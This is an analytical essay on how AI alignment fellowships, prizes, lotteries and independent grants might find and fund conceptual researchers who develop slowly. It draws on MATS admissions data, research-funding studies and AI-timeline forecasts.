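Most of the people who continue in this example are false positives. In the middle row of the table, about two of the six would become good researchers. The other four each spend another 40 weeks on work that won't lead where they hoped, and the two good ones still have less than a 50% chance of being recognized.

The effects on people's careers can be serious. Of 18 fellows who answered MATS's follow-up about five months after the 2024 extension, three had no paid work. In an earlier survey, which 16 fellows answered, some said they were taking large personal and professional risks to get into AI safety, and some doubted that research suited them at all. The samples are small, and unemployment doesn't make someone a false positive, especially in a field with few jobs. But if even selected fellows have these problems, a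 program should be careful about asking less promising people to risk another year.

Long trials can also crowd out newcomers after the decision to admit them. In January 2026 MATS estimated that about 60% of fellows' time with the program falls in the extension. If mentors gave two hours a week during the main program and half an hour a week during the extension, the extension would take about 27% of all their time with fellows. If they gave one hour a week during the extension, it would take 43%.

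Supporters of longer trials can reply that an unsuccessful year isn't necessarily wasted, because someone who has tried several ideas with a mentor has better grounds for leaving than someone who received a form rejection. People who are turned away early also don't always move on to other work. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would probably have done without the program, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor. Some of them might have taken longer to discover that the work didn't suit them.

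The reply works only if somebody is willing to raise the question of stopping. The Residency's Incubation track, for people founding new research agendas, requires a 90-day plan that states in advance what would make them stop or change direction. A program for newcomers could ask for the same and still give them a year to produce good work. No fellow left the 2024 extension early, though a third of those surveyed said their output had fallen below their own expectations.

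## Do second applications and other ways in recover people the main screen missed?

A longer trial helps only people who get in. Everyone else has to apply again or find another route, and those who later succeed are some evidence of whom the first screen missed.

### Returning applicants at MATS

For summer 2026, 567 MATS applicants said they had applied before and 1,633 were first-timers. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors listed 86 of the returning applicants (15.2%) and 102 of the first-timers (6.2%) as people they wanted. Returning applicants were therefore 26% of the pool but 46% of the people mentors wanted. If MATS had rejected most of those 86 before, its earlier screens had stopped dozens of people its mentors later wanted.

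The analysts' figures for the empirical track don't support their claim that returning applicants gain mostly by passing the early stages and that mentors don't see returning and first-time applicants very differently.

| | Returning | First-time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached mentors on the empirical track, of all applicants | 278 of 567 (49%) | 513 of 1,633 (31%) | 1.6 |
| Listed by a mentor, of those who reached mentors | 72 of 278 (25.9%) | 75 of 513 (14.6%) | 1.8 |

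Returning applicants had at least as big an advantage with mentors as they had at earlier stages. The 95% confidence intervals in the second row, 21.1% to 31.4% and 11.8% to 17.9%, don't overlap. If mentors saw no difference between the groups, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times. The fall from an overall ratio of 2.4 to one of 1.8, which probably struck the analysts, only means that the early stages also contributed to the overall advantage.

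The central score doesn't explain the mentors' preference either. Among those who reached mentors, returning applicants averaged 2.51 out of 4 and first-timers averaged 2.44. Mentors either saw something in returning applicants that the score mostly didn't reflect, or already knew some of them.

Returning applicants may have improved since their last attempt, or they may have been stronger all along, because people who came close have more reason to try again. They may also have learned how to fill in the form. Practice with the form should help most when a language model grades it, and less with mentors, who can also use interviews and work tests. The advantage didn't shrink when mentors made the selection, so practice probably isn't the whole explanation, although someone who has applied before may also be better at choosing mentors.

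Self-selection is harder to rule out. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the first time, and mentors list 30% of the 150 strong applicants and 2% of the other 850, or 62 people (6.2%). Of those left off the lists, 42 of the 105 strong applicants reapply, as do 47 of the 833 others. If nobody has improved, mentors will list 15.2% of these 89 people. Self-selection alone can therefore reproduce MATS's figures if strong applicants are about seven times as likely as weak ones to reapply. That is a large difference, so some improvement seems likely too.

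In this example, second applications recover about 13 of the 105 strong people whom mentors first passed over. Another 63 never reapply.

If returning applicants were strong all along, a second application mainly corrects bad luck. It helps slow developers who weren't ready the first time only if they have improved since. The application form asked only whether someone had applied before, so the answers don't distinguish a person who narrowly missed a place six months ago from one whom MATS rejected outright three years ago. The analysts recommend recording the earlier cohort and result. MATS could then compare people who did equally well last time but waited different lengths of time to reapply. If those who waited longer did better this time, that would be some evidence of growth.

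### Routes around the central score

In summer 2026 MATS also sent some people to mentors regardless of their central score. Fourteen advanced because they scored in the top 10% on a coding test, and MATS reports that mentors listed five of them (36%). Mentors listed none of the 14 lowest scorers who advanced in the usual way, and the analysts conclude from this comparison that the coding-test route added clear value.

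This comparison makes the coding route look better than it is. The 14 low scorers had an average central score of 0.06, so low that some of their scores were probably missing or meaningless. The coding group averaged 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 average for everyone who reached mentors on the empirical track. Mentors listed 19% of that larger group, so we would expect them to list two or three of 14 people picked from it at random, and five or more about one time in ten.

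A bigger route admitted people whom the language model had recommended for particular streams. Excluding those it recommended only to Neel Nanda, this route admitted 118 people, and mentors listed 13 of them (11%). This is below the usual rate, but most of those 13 would probably not have got through on their central score alone.

Among 23 of Nanda's own trainees, nine had passed the central score and 14 had failed it. Mentors listed five of the nine and eight of the 14, so passing made no visible difference. The analysts still argue that the score was right to place the 14 below the bar, but they put the bar at 0.00 and the group's average at 2.12, which is above the bar.

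Nanda runs his own selection process, so these results may largely reflect his opinion of his trainees. If so, a mentor who had seen candidates' work for some time wanted people whom the central score would have screened out. That fits the view that extended contact reveals things an application doesn't, but the group had only 14 people, and MATS warns against reading much into groups that small.

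The results transfer poorly to theorists. A coding test produces a score within hours without an expert having to read anything, but nobody has a comparable test of whether someone can find the right definition of a problem. Nanda's trainees work on experiments, which give a mentor something concrete to judge. A place on a mentor's list isn't proof of good work. Side routes like these also favour people who are already outstanding in one respect, which a slow developer may not be yet.

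### After a narrow rejection

Medical research has much better data on what happens to people after a rejection. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, a major research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It compared 561 who narrowly won a grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. Before the decision, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 11 measures, including publications, citations and the standing of their institutions. The winners then received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

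Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the near-miss group and the winners published about the same number of papers over the next ten years. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. So among applicants near the cutoff who stayed, those the NIH turned away did at least as well as those it funded.

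Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss raised a scientist's chance of permanently leaving the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points. Among 623 people, that would be about 78 additional departures. Some of these scientists may have found other funders or good jobs in industry, but the NIH lost people whose earlier records gave no sign that they were worse than the winners.

The paper is better known for its claim that failure makes people stronger. Wang and colleagues tested whether the near-miss group did better than the winners only because its weaker members had given up. They removed winners with unusually poor records until the same share of each group remained. The near-miss group still did better, so the researchers concluded that failure itself had probably improved the work of those who persisted.

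Later research casts doubt on that conclusion. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among people close to the cutoff who later reapplied, the rejected ones again had more highly cited papers than the funded ones. But when the researchers counted everyone near the cutoff, including people who never reapplied, the difference disappeared.

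Rejected applicants may tend to reapply only when their recent work has gone well. Suppose 20 funded and 20 rejected applicants are equally good. Ten of the funded applicants apply again for reasons unrelated to how their work is going, while the only rejected applicants who reapply are the five with the best recent papers. Those five will look better than the ten, though rejection improved nobody. Removing the weakest five of the ten doesn't solve the problem, because it compares the best half of an ordinary group with the best quarter of the rejected applicants. A peer reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* thought the case against rejection improving applicants was even stronger than the paper suggested, because a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, seemed to account for the apparent effect.

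There is much more agreement that rejection discourages people from applying again. Traag and colleagues estimate that an otherwise average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years if they had won early funding, and a 29% chance if they hadn't. They found no consistent sign that reviewers favoured previous winners. According to The Scientist's *Study*, Thijs Bol and colleagues found that people in the Netherlands who just missed an early-career award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who just got one, partly because they applied less often.

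Applicants to alignment programs may give up even more readily than these scientists, who had already spent years training for their careers. Inviting applicants to reapply takes little effort. Traag and colleagues suggest giving near-miss applicants specific feedback and help with the next application. They also note that Canada's health research funder offers bridge grants to highly ranked applicants it can't fund. MATS could start with the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list.

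This wouldn't reach most slow developers, who tend to score far below the cutoff. A program can learn about them only by following all its rejected applicants, which at least one medical program has done. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* compares accepted and rejected applicants to a Harvard training program for early-career researchers. Of the 180 rejected applicants who were still in the field, 105 (58%) later won NIH funding, compared with 47 of 65 accepted ones (72%). Most of those 180 therefore found another way to get funded, though the comparison leaves out applicants who quit the field. The evaluators found usable publication records for 361 of the 378 rejected applicants, which suggests that tracing people is easier than programs tend to assume, at least in a field where nearly everyone publishes in journals.

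### Refine

The most direct attempt to find unusual conceptual thinkers was Refine, a three-month program that Adam Shimi ran in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI alignment company. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains that Shimi thought the field needed far more varied approaches. Newcomers who learn from established researchers tend to absorb their assumptions, which makes it harder to try anything very different. Shimi also thought many people wrongly believed they had to know all the literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. These beliefs could stop capable people from applying.

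Refine chose people for their resourcefulness first, then for their access to unusual ideas, and only then for their understanding of alignment. The five participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers reason. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed each idea's assumptions and weaknesses with Shimi, and either developed it or wrote it up and moved on. Shimi was the only mentor, partly to avoid taking time from the few conceptual researchers. He also tried not to evaluate participants during the program, because he thought constant judgement was corrosive.

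A few weeks after Refine ended, Shimi gave it 0 out of 5 on its aim of producing researchers with radically different agendas (Conjecture, *What I Learned Running Refine*, 2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help build the field, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly.

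Shimi blamed recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups linked to effective altruism and the rationalist community, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he was never going to end up with a linguist or a sociologist. A program that recruits through communities it already knows will miss most unfamiliar thinkers, however open-minded its reviewers are. Recruitment did reach beyond the field's usual countries, with four participants from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia.

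He also thought he should have selected more strongly for four traits: wanting to start conceptual work at once, coping with the strain of independent research, generating ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most participants did well on these overall, but each had at least one to improve. A stricter screen for these traits would probably exclude slow developers, because someone who will generate good ideas in three years may not be able to do so now.

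Finally, he criticized the teaching. He would have spent more time at the start on the current state of research, explicit exercises, and finding gaps in participants' understanding of the problem. He had spent much of his mentoring working out how their ideas related to alignment at all.

Participants still benefited from Refine. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, met many other researchers and became more productive. All five said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply, although some participants had worked on it before they arrived.

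At least two participants went on to build research organisations. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped launch Timaeus and ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment, and was still writing about the field in October 2026. Timaeus started with singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how systems such as neural networks learn. Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal to work on agent foundations.

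These later careers don't clearly overturn Shimi's score, since founding an organisation isn't the same as doing good conceptual research. Leake wrote that Orthogonal largely shared the view of AI risk held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, so its agenda was not radically different. Timaeus fits that description better, because it took its main tool from outside alignment research. A generous judge might now give Refine one out of five. Nobody has shown that either founder would have done less without Refine, or that another program had rejected them.

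The original verdict came about four months after the program began, and logical induction and infra-Bayesianism both took longer than that. By Shimi's description, two of Refine's five participants were still developing an agenda or still learning, so a score of zero meant only that they hadn't succeeded yet. Four months was enough time to see that Refine had recruited too narrowly, which was visible on the first day, but not enough to identify a slow developer.

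Five people are also too few to judge the design. If each had a 30% chance of producing a radically different agenda, all five would still fail 17% of the time.

Checking again later would have taken little time. Five established researchers, including Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, had agreed to read the work of at least some participants. If each had spent three hours on this after two years and three more after five, the total would have been 30 hours, not much more than the 24 hours of mentoring budgeted earlier for one short trial. But a program can't wait five years to decide whether to run again. Shimi stopped partly because Conjecture had other research he thought was more neglected, and because he thought MATS was already training conceptual researchers well.

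### Writing, prizes, part-time projects and lotteries

Other routes let people show what they can do without first getting a full-time place. Nobody appears to have compared how well these routes find conceptual researchers, so the entries in this table are judgements.

| Route | Whom it could catch | Whom it would still miss | Expert time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public writing | People who keep working on a subject for years | Poor explainers and people nobody reads | Little per post, but no one is obliged to read it |
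| Prize problems | People with no record who can solve a set problem | People whose talent is for asking new questions | Hours for each serious entry |
| Part-time projects | People who can't leave a job or degree | People who need long periods of concentration | A regular meeting with each team |
| Partial lottery | People just below the cutoff | Most people far below it | None beyond the usual screen |

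Public writing suits slow developers best because it has no deadline and leaves a dated record. Comparing two essays written three years apart shows whether the writer has improved, which a single application can't show. A program could ask each applicant for two such essays and have an expert spend an hour on them. For 50 applicants, this would take about as much time as two short trials.

But people have to keep writing long enough to build that record. In 2022 Shimi observed that the Alignment Forum gave even established researchers little feedback and newcomers almost none. Someone writing alone could repeat the same mistake for years or become discouraged. Judging people by their writing also disadvantages the theorists Wentworth described, who think well but explain themselves badly. And now that AI systems can draft text, writing is weaker evidence of the author's own thinking. According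 to MATS, its summer 2026 process implicitly penalised applicants whose text a detector attributed to AI, and the analysts want a clearer policy.

A prize draws attention to work that experts might otherwise ignore. The nonprofit ALTER Israel (2025) announced an annual prize for AI safety research done in Israel. Three advisers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, make the final assessment. If experts spent two hours on each of 100 entries, it would take 200 hours, enough for eight short trials. If less specialised readers first cut the entries to ten, the experts would need only 20 hours, but those readers might reject the strangest good entry.

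Prizes work best when a solution is easy to check. A committee can verify a proof without knowing anything about its author, so a contest to prove a given theorem could find a capable mathematician with no credentials. A contest for the best new way of stating the alignment problem would require the same difficult judgement as an admissions screen. Both contests also favour people who can afford to work for months without pay.

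Part-time projects let people try the subject before giving up anything else. According to *Contributors*, Alfred Harwood finished a PhD in physics, took part in AI Safety Camp in January 2024 and became interested in agent foundations. His case shows that a short project can bring an experienced scientist into conceptual work, but he already had a research record, so he isn't an example of someone other screens would have missed. Programs that allow part-time work can also take many people, as SPAR, a remote program, did when it took about 300 in one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS.

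A project leader who meets a team of four for an hour a week over 12 weeks spends three hours per person, an eighth as much as in a short trial. The leader sees much less of each participant and may find it hard to tell who had which idea. But a slow developer could take part in several projects over two or three years while keeping a job, and different leaders would give more independent opinions than one mentor could.

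A partial lottery accepts the best candidates outright and draws lots among those near the cutoff. Traag and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the reputational effect of winning or losing, since everyone would know that luck had played a part. Suppose the program in the earlier model of 1,000 applicants gives 40 places to the top scorers and draws the other ten from the next 100. On average, it would find about 0.5 fewer capable people per round than if it took the top 50.

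In that model, the very able slow developer's chance of a place would barely rise, from 2.9% to 3.0%, because they would usually score too low to enter the draw. If the program drew the ten from everyone outside the top 40, the chance would be 3.2%. Even if it gave out all 50 places by lottery, it would be only 5%.

A lottery is more useful for measuring misses. The ten people who win a place and the 90 who don't differ only by luck, so any consistent difference in what they later achieve must come from having had the place. Comparing the ten with the 40 top scorers would also show whether the program had set its cutoff sensibly. But only one or two of the ten in each round would be capable, so a program would have to run the lottery for years to learn much.

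## Can independent grants give people time without a mentor?

An independent grant pays someone to do research outside any program and without an assigned mentor. The researcher sends a funder a plan and a budget, and if the funder agrees, nobody has to judge the work again until the money runs out. Someone who develops slowly could use such a grant to keep working after a fellowship ends, or without ever having won a fellowship.

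### How the route has changed since 2021

In 2021, the year before he trained theorists at MATS, John Wentworth published a guide to getting into independent alignment research. He expected to earn about $90,000 that year while choosing his own problems and publishing most of his results on online forums. He advised newcomers to learn the background, find a problem where they knew something others in the field didn't, explain their ideas in public and apply for funding. He thought graduate-level training in a subject like mathematics or computer science would probably help. For funding, he described the Long-Term Future Fund, which had a simple application and made decisions fairly quickly.

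That fund closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds, the grantmaking project that ran it. The average grant was about $43,000, though some went to organisations. That amount would support one person for about nine months at the $4,800 a month that MATS paid its fellows in summer 2023. In 2024 the fund published a list of fictionalised borderline grants, which includes a six-month stipend to continue independent AI safety research.

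People can still apply for this kind of money, but from newer funders. EA Funds has started a Transformative AI Fund, which individuals can apply to at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The new fund began with about $1 million, enough for 23 grants of the old fund's average size, and is trying to raise more. EA Funds plans to publish its first report on the fund's grants before the end of 2026.

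Up to three-quarters of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform started by Oliver Habryka, who helped manage the old fund. According to the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, individuals can apply there too. The organisers expected to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, at least 40% of what the old fund had distributed in nine years, and to hold a new round about every three months. But individuals will compete with organisations for the money.

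The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, also accepts applications from individuals. Its *Secure AI Grant* offers $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, enough for about 50 grants of $100,000. Grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000, and the institute aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline. It also funds multi-year projects, although it may pay for longer ones in instalments.

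Two other large funders suit an independent theorist less well. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a career program that covers self-study at any career stage. It also has a capacity-building program open to individuals, but *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* says this program is not mainly intended to fund research itself. A newcomer might therefore get money to learn the subject but not to spend two years on their own theory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists grants to organisations, including a network for people working on agent foundations.

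So the route Wentworth described still exists, but its best-known funder is gone and the replacements don't have a track record yet. Giving What We Can, which assesses charitable funds, tells donors in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it couldn't apply its assessment of the old fund to the new one because the team and scope had changed.

### Why a grant might suit a conceptual researcher

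A grant takes no mentor time, but experts still have to read applications. If an expert spends two hours on each application and the funder supports one applicant in five, each grant takes ten expert hours, compared with 24 for a short trial. For the same expert time, grants would find more good researchers if each grant were more than 42% as likely to find one as a short trial. Experts can also read applications whenever they have time, whereas a mentor has to be available every week.

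Grantees can also choose what to work on. A MATS fellow works within a mentor's agenda, but a grantee can spend months on a question no mentor has thought of and switch to another without asking permission.

Conceptual researchers may need this freedom more than experimenters do, because fewer employers want them. In their 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues found that most small alignment organisations exist to pursue the ideas of one Connector and have little use for a second one. Most organisations would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of important ideas, but a newcomer needs money and time to build that record.

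EA Funds argues that funders should also decide quickly, since applicants who wait too long may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. Some would be better off with the PhD, which provides several years of income, a supervisor and colleagues. But a PhD application is another screen, and the student then needs a supervisor willing to support the topic.

### The funder is also a screen

A funder often decides whom to support on less evidence than a mentor has. At Foresight, strong submissions go to technical advisers, and applicants who advance may have to answer written questions or take a short call. A mentor, by contrast, has spent 24 hours with the person by the end of a short trial. The funder's decision is more like a fellowship's first review, where slow developers are least likely to do well.

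Wentworth thought researchers had to explain their ideas publicly to get paid, because grantmakers and other researchers can't support ideas they don't understand. This is reasonable, but it means that theorists who explain their ideas badly will struggle to get funding for the time they need.

The funders interviewed in 2024 thought there were already plenty of talented applicants. They preferred a few established directions, such as MATS mentors' agendas and Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals, to many speculative new agendas. yams and colleagues inferred that these funders would prefer independent researchers to work like Iterators, making plausible contributions to existing approaches. A Connector with an unfamiliar theory could therefore meet the same resistance from a funder as from a fellowship.

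Newer statements are more open to unusual ideas. When EA Funds launched the new fund in August 2026, it wrote that a lot of early-stage funding starts from the funder's view of what should exist, but that it wants to be more open-ended and expects many of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have thought to ask for. It also wrote that the field has many ways to find and develop people but too few organisations, so an applicant ready to start an organisation fits its plan better than one who needs two years to think.

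Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a current call for proposals, encourages speculative, high-risk projects but gives priority to strong teams with proven expertise. Slow developers need a funder who will also take a risk on unproven people.

The method Lightcone Commons uses could help applicants whom most reviewers dislike. Each evaluator lists projects in the order they would fund them, and each donor then decides how much of their money to allocate according to each list. Habryka told Austin Chen that donors make this decision after seeing the evaluators' reasoning and what an extra million dollars would fund.

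Suppose nine of ten evaluators rank an unusual proposal last and one ranks it first. A committee that averaged their rankings would reject it, but on Lightcone Commons it could get money if a donor trusted the evaluator who ranked it first with part of their budget. In the medical-school grant experiment, reviewers marked proposals in their own specialty more harshly. Ranking reduces this problem because even a harsh evaluator has to put something first. The Lightcone Commons method will also sometimes fund a bad idea that has one enthusiastic supporter.

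Habryka and Caleb Parikh, who led the old fund, both think people who do research can judge it better than full-time grantmakers can. The old fund therefore relied mainly on part-time managers with other jobs in the field. Parikh concedes that dedicated staff are better at handling many small grants, and the new fund will have a full-time team. Applicants may get faster answers from it, but a strange conceptual proposal may need a reader who works on similar problems. The team could handle most applications itself and pay researchers to read the few it can't judge.

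### What patient funding did for biologists

Some economists think funders get more original work if they tolerate early failure and reward success only in the long run. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested this idea in *Incentives and Creativity*. They compared 73 American life scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, with nearly 400 others of similar promise who relied mainly on the NIH.

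HHMI appointed people for five years, was lenient at the first review, and phased out its funding over two years if it decided not to renew. It funded the person, who was free to change direction. An NIH grant typically lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project, and ended without a phase-out if the NIH didn't renew it.

HHMI chose outstanding scientists, so comparing its investigators with other biologists would mostly have measured how well it chose. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared them with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to winners whose records resembled those of HHMI investigators. They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments. This removes any constant difference between the groups, though HHMI may still have chosen people who were about to improve for reasons their records didn't show.

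HHMI investigators published an estimated 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least cited work from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages, and they moved towards newer lines of research.

Azoulay and colleagues took the extra failures as evidence that investigators were taking more risks, but failures rose by about the same proportion as total output. The share of papers that failed therefore barely changed, which weakens that evidence. The share that became major hits rose by about 40%, which is an excellent result for a funder who cares mostly about hits.

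The study also can't separate the effect of patience from everything else that came with an appointment. HHMI gave its investigators generous funding and prestige, and leading scientists gave them feedback. An alignment grant that provided only money and time would lack the prestige and feedback, which may have contributed to the investigators' success.

These biologists also differ greatly from newcomers to alignment. Like the near-miss scientists in the NIH study, they had years of training and a publication record. They already ran laboratories, worked with other scientists every day, and did experiments that could show them when an idea was wrong. HHMI's patience helped people already recognised as good. The study didn't test whether patience helps before anyone knows if a person is good, which is when a slow developer needs it.

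### What happened to independent alignment researchers

The closest thing to a count of independent alignment researchers comes from a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programs. Of the 72 who replied, 29% (about 21 people) said they were doing alignment research independently. Another 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control (keeping AI systems safe even if they have harmful aims).

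Only 46% of alumni replied, which implies there were about 157 in all. The true share who worked independently could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the non-respondents did, to about two-thirds, if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range. People still in the field may have been more likely to reply.

Even if the 29% figure were exact, it wouldn't show whether independent research works, because it only describes what people were doing at one time. It doesn't measure how good their research was, how long they had been doing it or who paid for it. It includes both experimenters and theorists, and only people MATS had accepted.

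The figure also doesn't distinguish people who chose independence from people who couldn't find a job. One respondent had about ten ideas they wanted to pursue on their own. Another had spent years applying for AI safety positions that fitted their circumstances and found living on short grants too stressful. Counting both as independent researchers would be little help in judging whether grants had given them the time they needed.

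Some alumni found the work lonely, including one who called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they had met through MATS made a great difference. Working alone can also damage conceptual research, because the researcher needs people to argue with. yams and colleagues warned that someone who holds too tightly to a theory without making it intelligible can fall into a pattern of rejection that keeps them from contributing or improving. A grant gives that person more time without giving them a reason to change their approach.

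Grant income can also be unpredictable. The Long-Term Future Fund had just started accepting applications at any time when Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported payments of $982,469 to 18 grantees in *July 2021*. By early 2025 it was trying fixed rounds again, with applications due on 15 February, answers by 31 March and most of the money by 30 April. At one point it also couldn't make grants that ran past 31 August 2025, so someone paid at the end of April under that rule could plan only four months ahead. The fund closed a year later.

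The fund closed partly because grants to individuals were among those that created the most legal difficulty for the organisation behind it. Parikh wrote that he had increasingly let the organisation's operational limits shape what he would consider. Some promising people may therefore have missed out for reasons unrelated to their ability. EA Funds is working on better procedures for such grants.

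### Short grants, advisers and long grants

Most small grants don't continue automatically. The researcher applies again, and the funder can judge what they did with the first grant as well as what they plan to do next. A slow developer may have nothing finished by then, so it matters a great deal what the funder counts as good progress.

Suppose a funder has 12 suitable applicants and $600,000, enough for 120 months of support at $5,000 a month. Three of the applicants would become good researchers, but the funder can't yet tell which. Those who develop at the usual pace show it within six months, while slow developers need 18. The funder could give all 12 people six months each and then renew four of them for another year, or give five people two years each.

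The table shows how many good researchers each plan would find on average. In the first plan, the funder renews anyone who is already clearly good and gives the remaining renewals to people with finished but unimportant work. In the second, it draws lots for the remaining renewals. In the third, each grantee also has an adviser, who recognises half of the slow developers by month six and never mistakes anyone else for one. The funder renews the people the adviser recognises before drawing lots.

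| Slow developers among the three | Short grants, renewed for finished work | Short grants, other renewals by lottery | Short grants with an adviser | Five two-year grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

If renewals depend on finished work, two-year grants do better once two of the three grantees are slow developers. If the funder chooses renewals by lot, short grants still do better with two slow developers and fall behind only when all three are slow. A funder that wants to find slow developers might therefore gain more by changing how it judges renewals than by making every first grant longer. It could ask grantees which ideas they had rejected and why, and compare the answers with their first applications. A grantee who gave more precise reasons than before would have made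 progress, even without a result to publish.

The adviser helps most in the table, but that depends on the invented 50% recognition rate. Meeting each of the 12 grantees for an hour a month would take 72 expert hours over the first six months, as much as three short trials. That may also be too little time to understand an unfamiliar theory. MATS alumni generally got less from mentors who had very little time for them. But one alum had been in a productive research dialogue with a mentor for almost two years, which suggests that a long-term adviser could be valuable if the two suit each other.

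The table assumes the funder picks five of the 12 applicants at random, so long grants do better than it shows if the funder can tell which applicants are more promising. They make most sense for people who, like HHMI's investigators, have already shown good judgement but need several years for a hard problem. Two years of secure income would also let someone tackle a harder question than they could risk if they had to apply again in month five.

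A funder could also borrow HHMI's practice of phasing out support. Three more months of pay for the eight people who weren't renewed would cost $120,000, a fifth of the budget in this example. It would give them time to look for work or apply elsewhere, but would leave money for only two of the four year-long renewals.

Grantees could get some of what they lose by not joining a program from one another. In the MATS survey, 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Grantees could share an office or meet regularly to criticise one another's work without using mentor time. Grants for such gatherings can be small. Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, lists $15,000 for an alignment residency in October 2025 and $5,000 for an alignment seminar in March 2026. Newcomers who meet only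 one another could still share the same mistake for months, so an experienced researcher might do more good by visiting the group occasionally than by dividing the same hours among people working alone.

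## Is it worth waiting for slow developers if AI research may soon be automated?

Longer trials and grants that allow for slow progress are worthwhile only if human conceptual research is still useful by the time a slow developer can do it. Someone who starts in November 2026 and needs three years will be ready in late 2029. By then AI systems may do this research better than any person, or companies may have built systems so powerful that it is too late to change how they behave. In either case, the person would be ready too late to help, even if the program had judged them correctly.

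Evidence against one of these outcomes isn't evidence against the other. If AI turns out to be bad at conceptual research, people will still have to do it, possibly before 2029.

### What a three-year wait costs

Suppose a program can support one of two people who will be equally good once they are ready. One needs another year and the other needs three. We can compare them by the number of useful years of work each can expect over the next decade. A year is useful if human conceptual research still matters when the year begins. We assume the chance that it stops mattering is the same every year.

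If there is a 50% chance that human conceptual alignment research still matters in three years, the chance that it stops mattering in any one year is about 21%. The slow developer's first working year has a 50% chance of being useful, the second 40%, and the last 12.5%. Over all their working years, this adds up to 1.9 expected useful years, compared with 3.4 for the nearly ready person. The slow developer would have to be about 1.7 times as good to be worth the same.

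| Chance that human conceptual work still matters in three years | Useful years, nearly ready person | Useful years, slow developer | How many times as good the slow developer must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.00 | 7.00 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 6.32 | 4.53 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 3.37 | 1.94 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.47 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 0.58 | 0.08 | 7.4 |

These figures leave out the cost of support, which is three times as high for the slow developer if both receive the same stipend until they are ready. At 50%, the slow developer would have to be more than five times as good to justify the money. A program could reduce the cost by renewing support one year at a time and stopping if human work no longer mattered. At 20%, it would then pay for about 1.9 years on average instead of three, but the slow developer would lose the security of a long grant.

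The figures also leave out the chance that either person would find support elsewhere. Nearly ready people are more likely to find it, and a place makes little difference to someone who would have succeeded without it. At 50%, and ignoring cost, the two people would be equally good choices if the nearly ready one had a 42% chance of getting the same help from another program and the slow developer had none. At 5%, that chance would have to be 86%.

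### How much time forecasters expect

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It may miss that target, but independent forecasters have recently predicted even earlier dates.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has shortened its timelines repeatedly this year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. At that point Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A company would choose such an AI over a team of the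 world's best human researchers working without AI.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecast was a reaction to an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical one, so the forecast relies heavily on an uncertain number.

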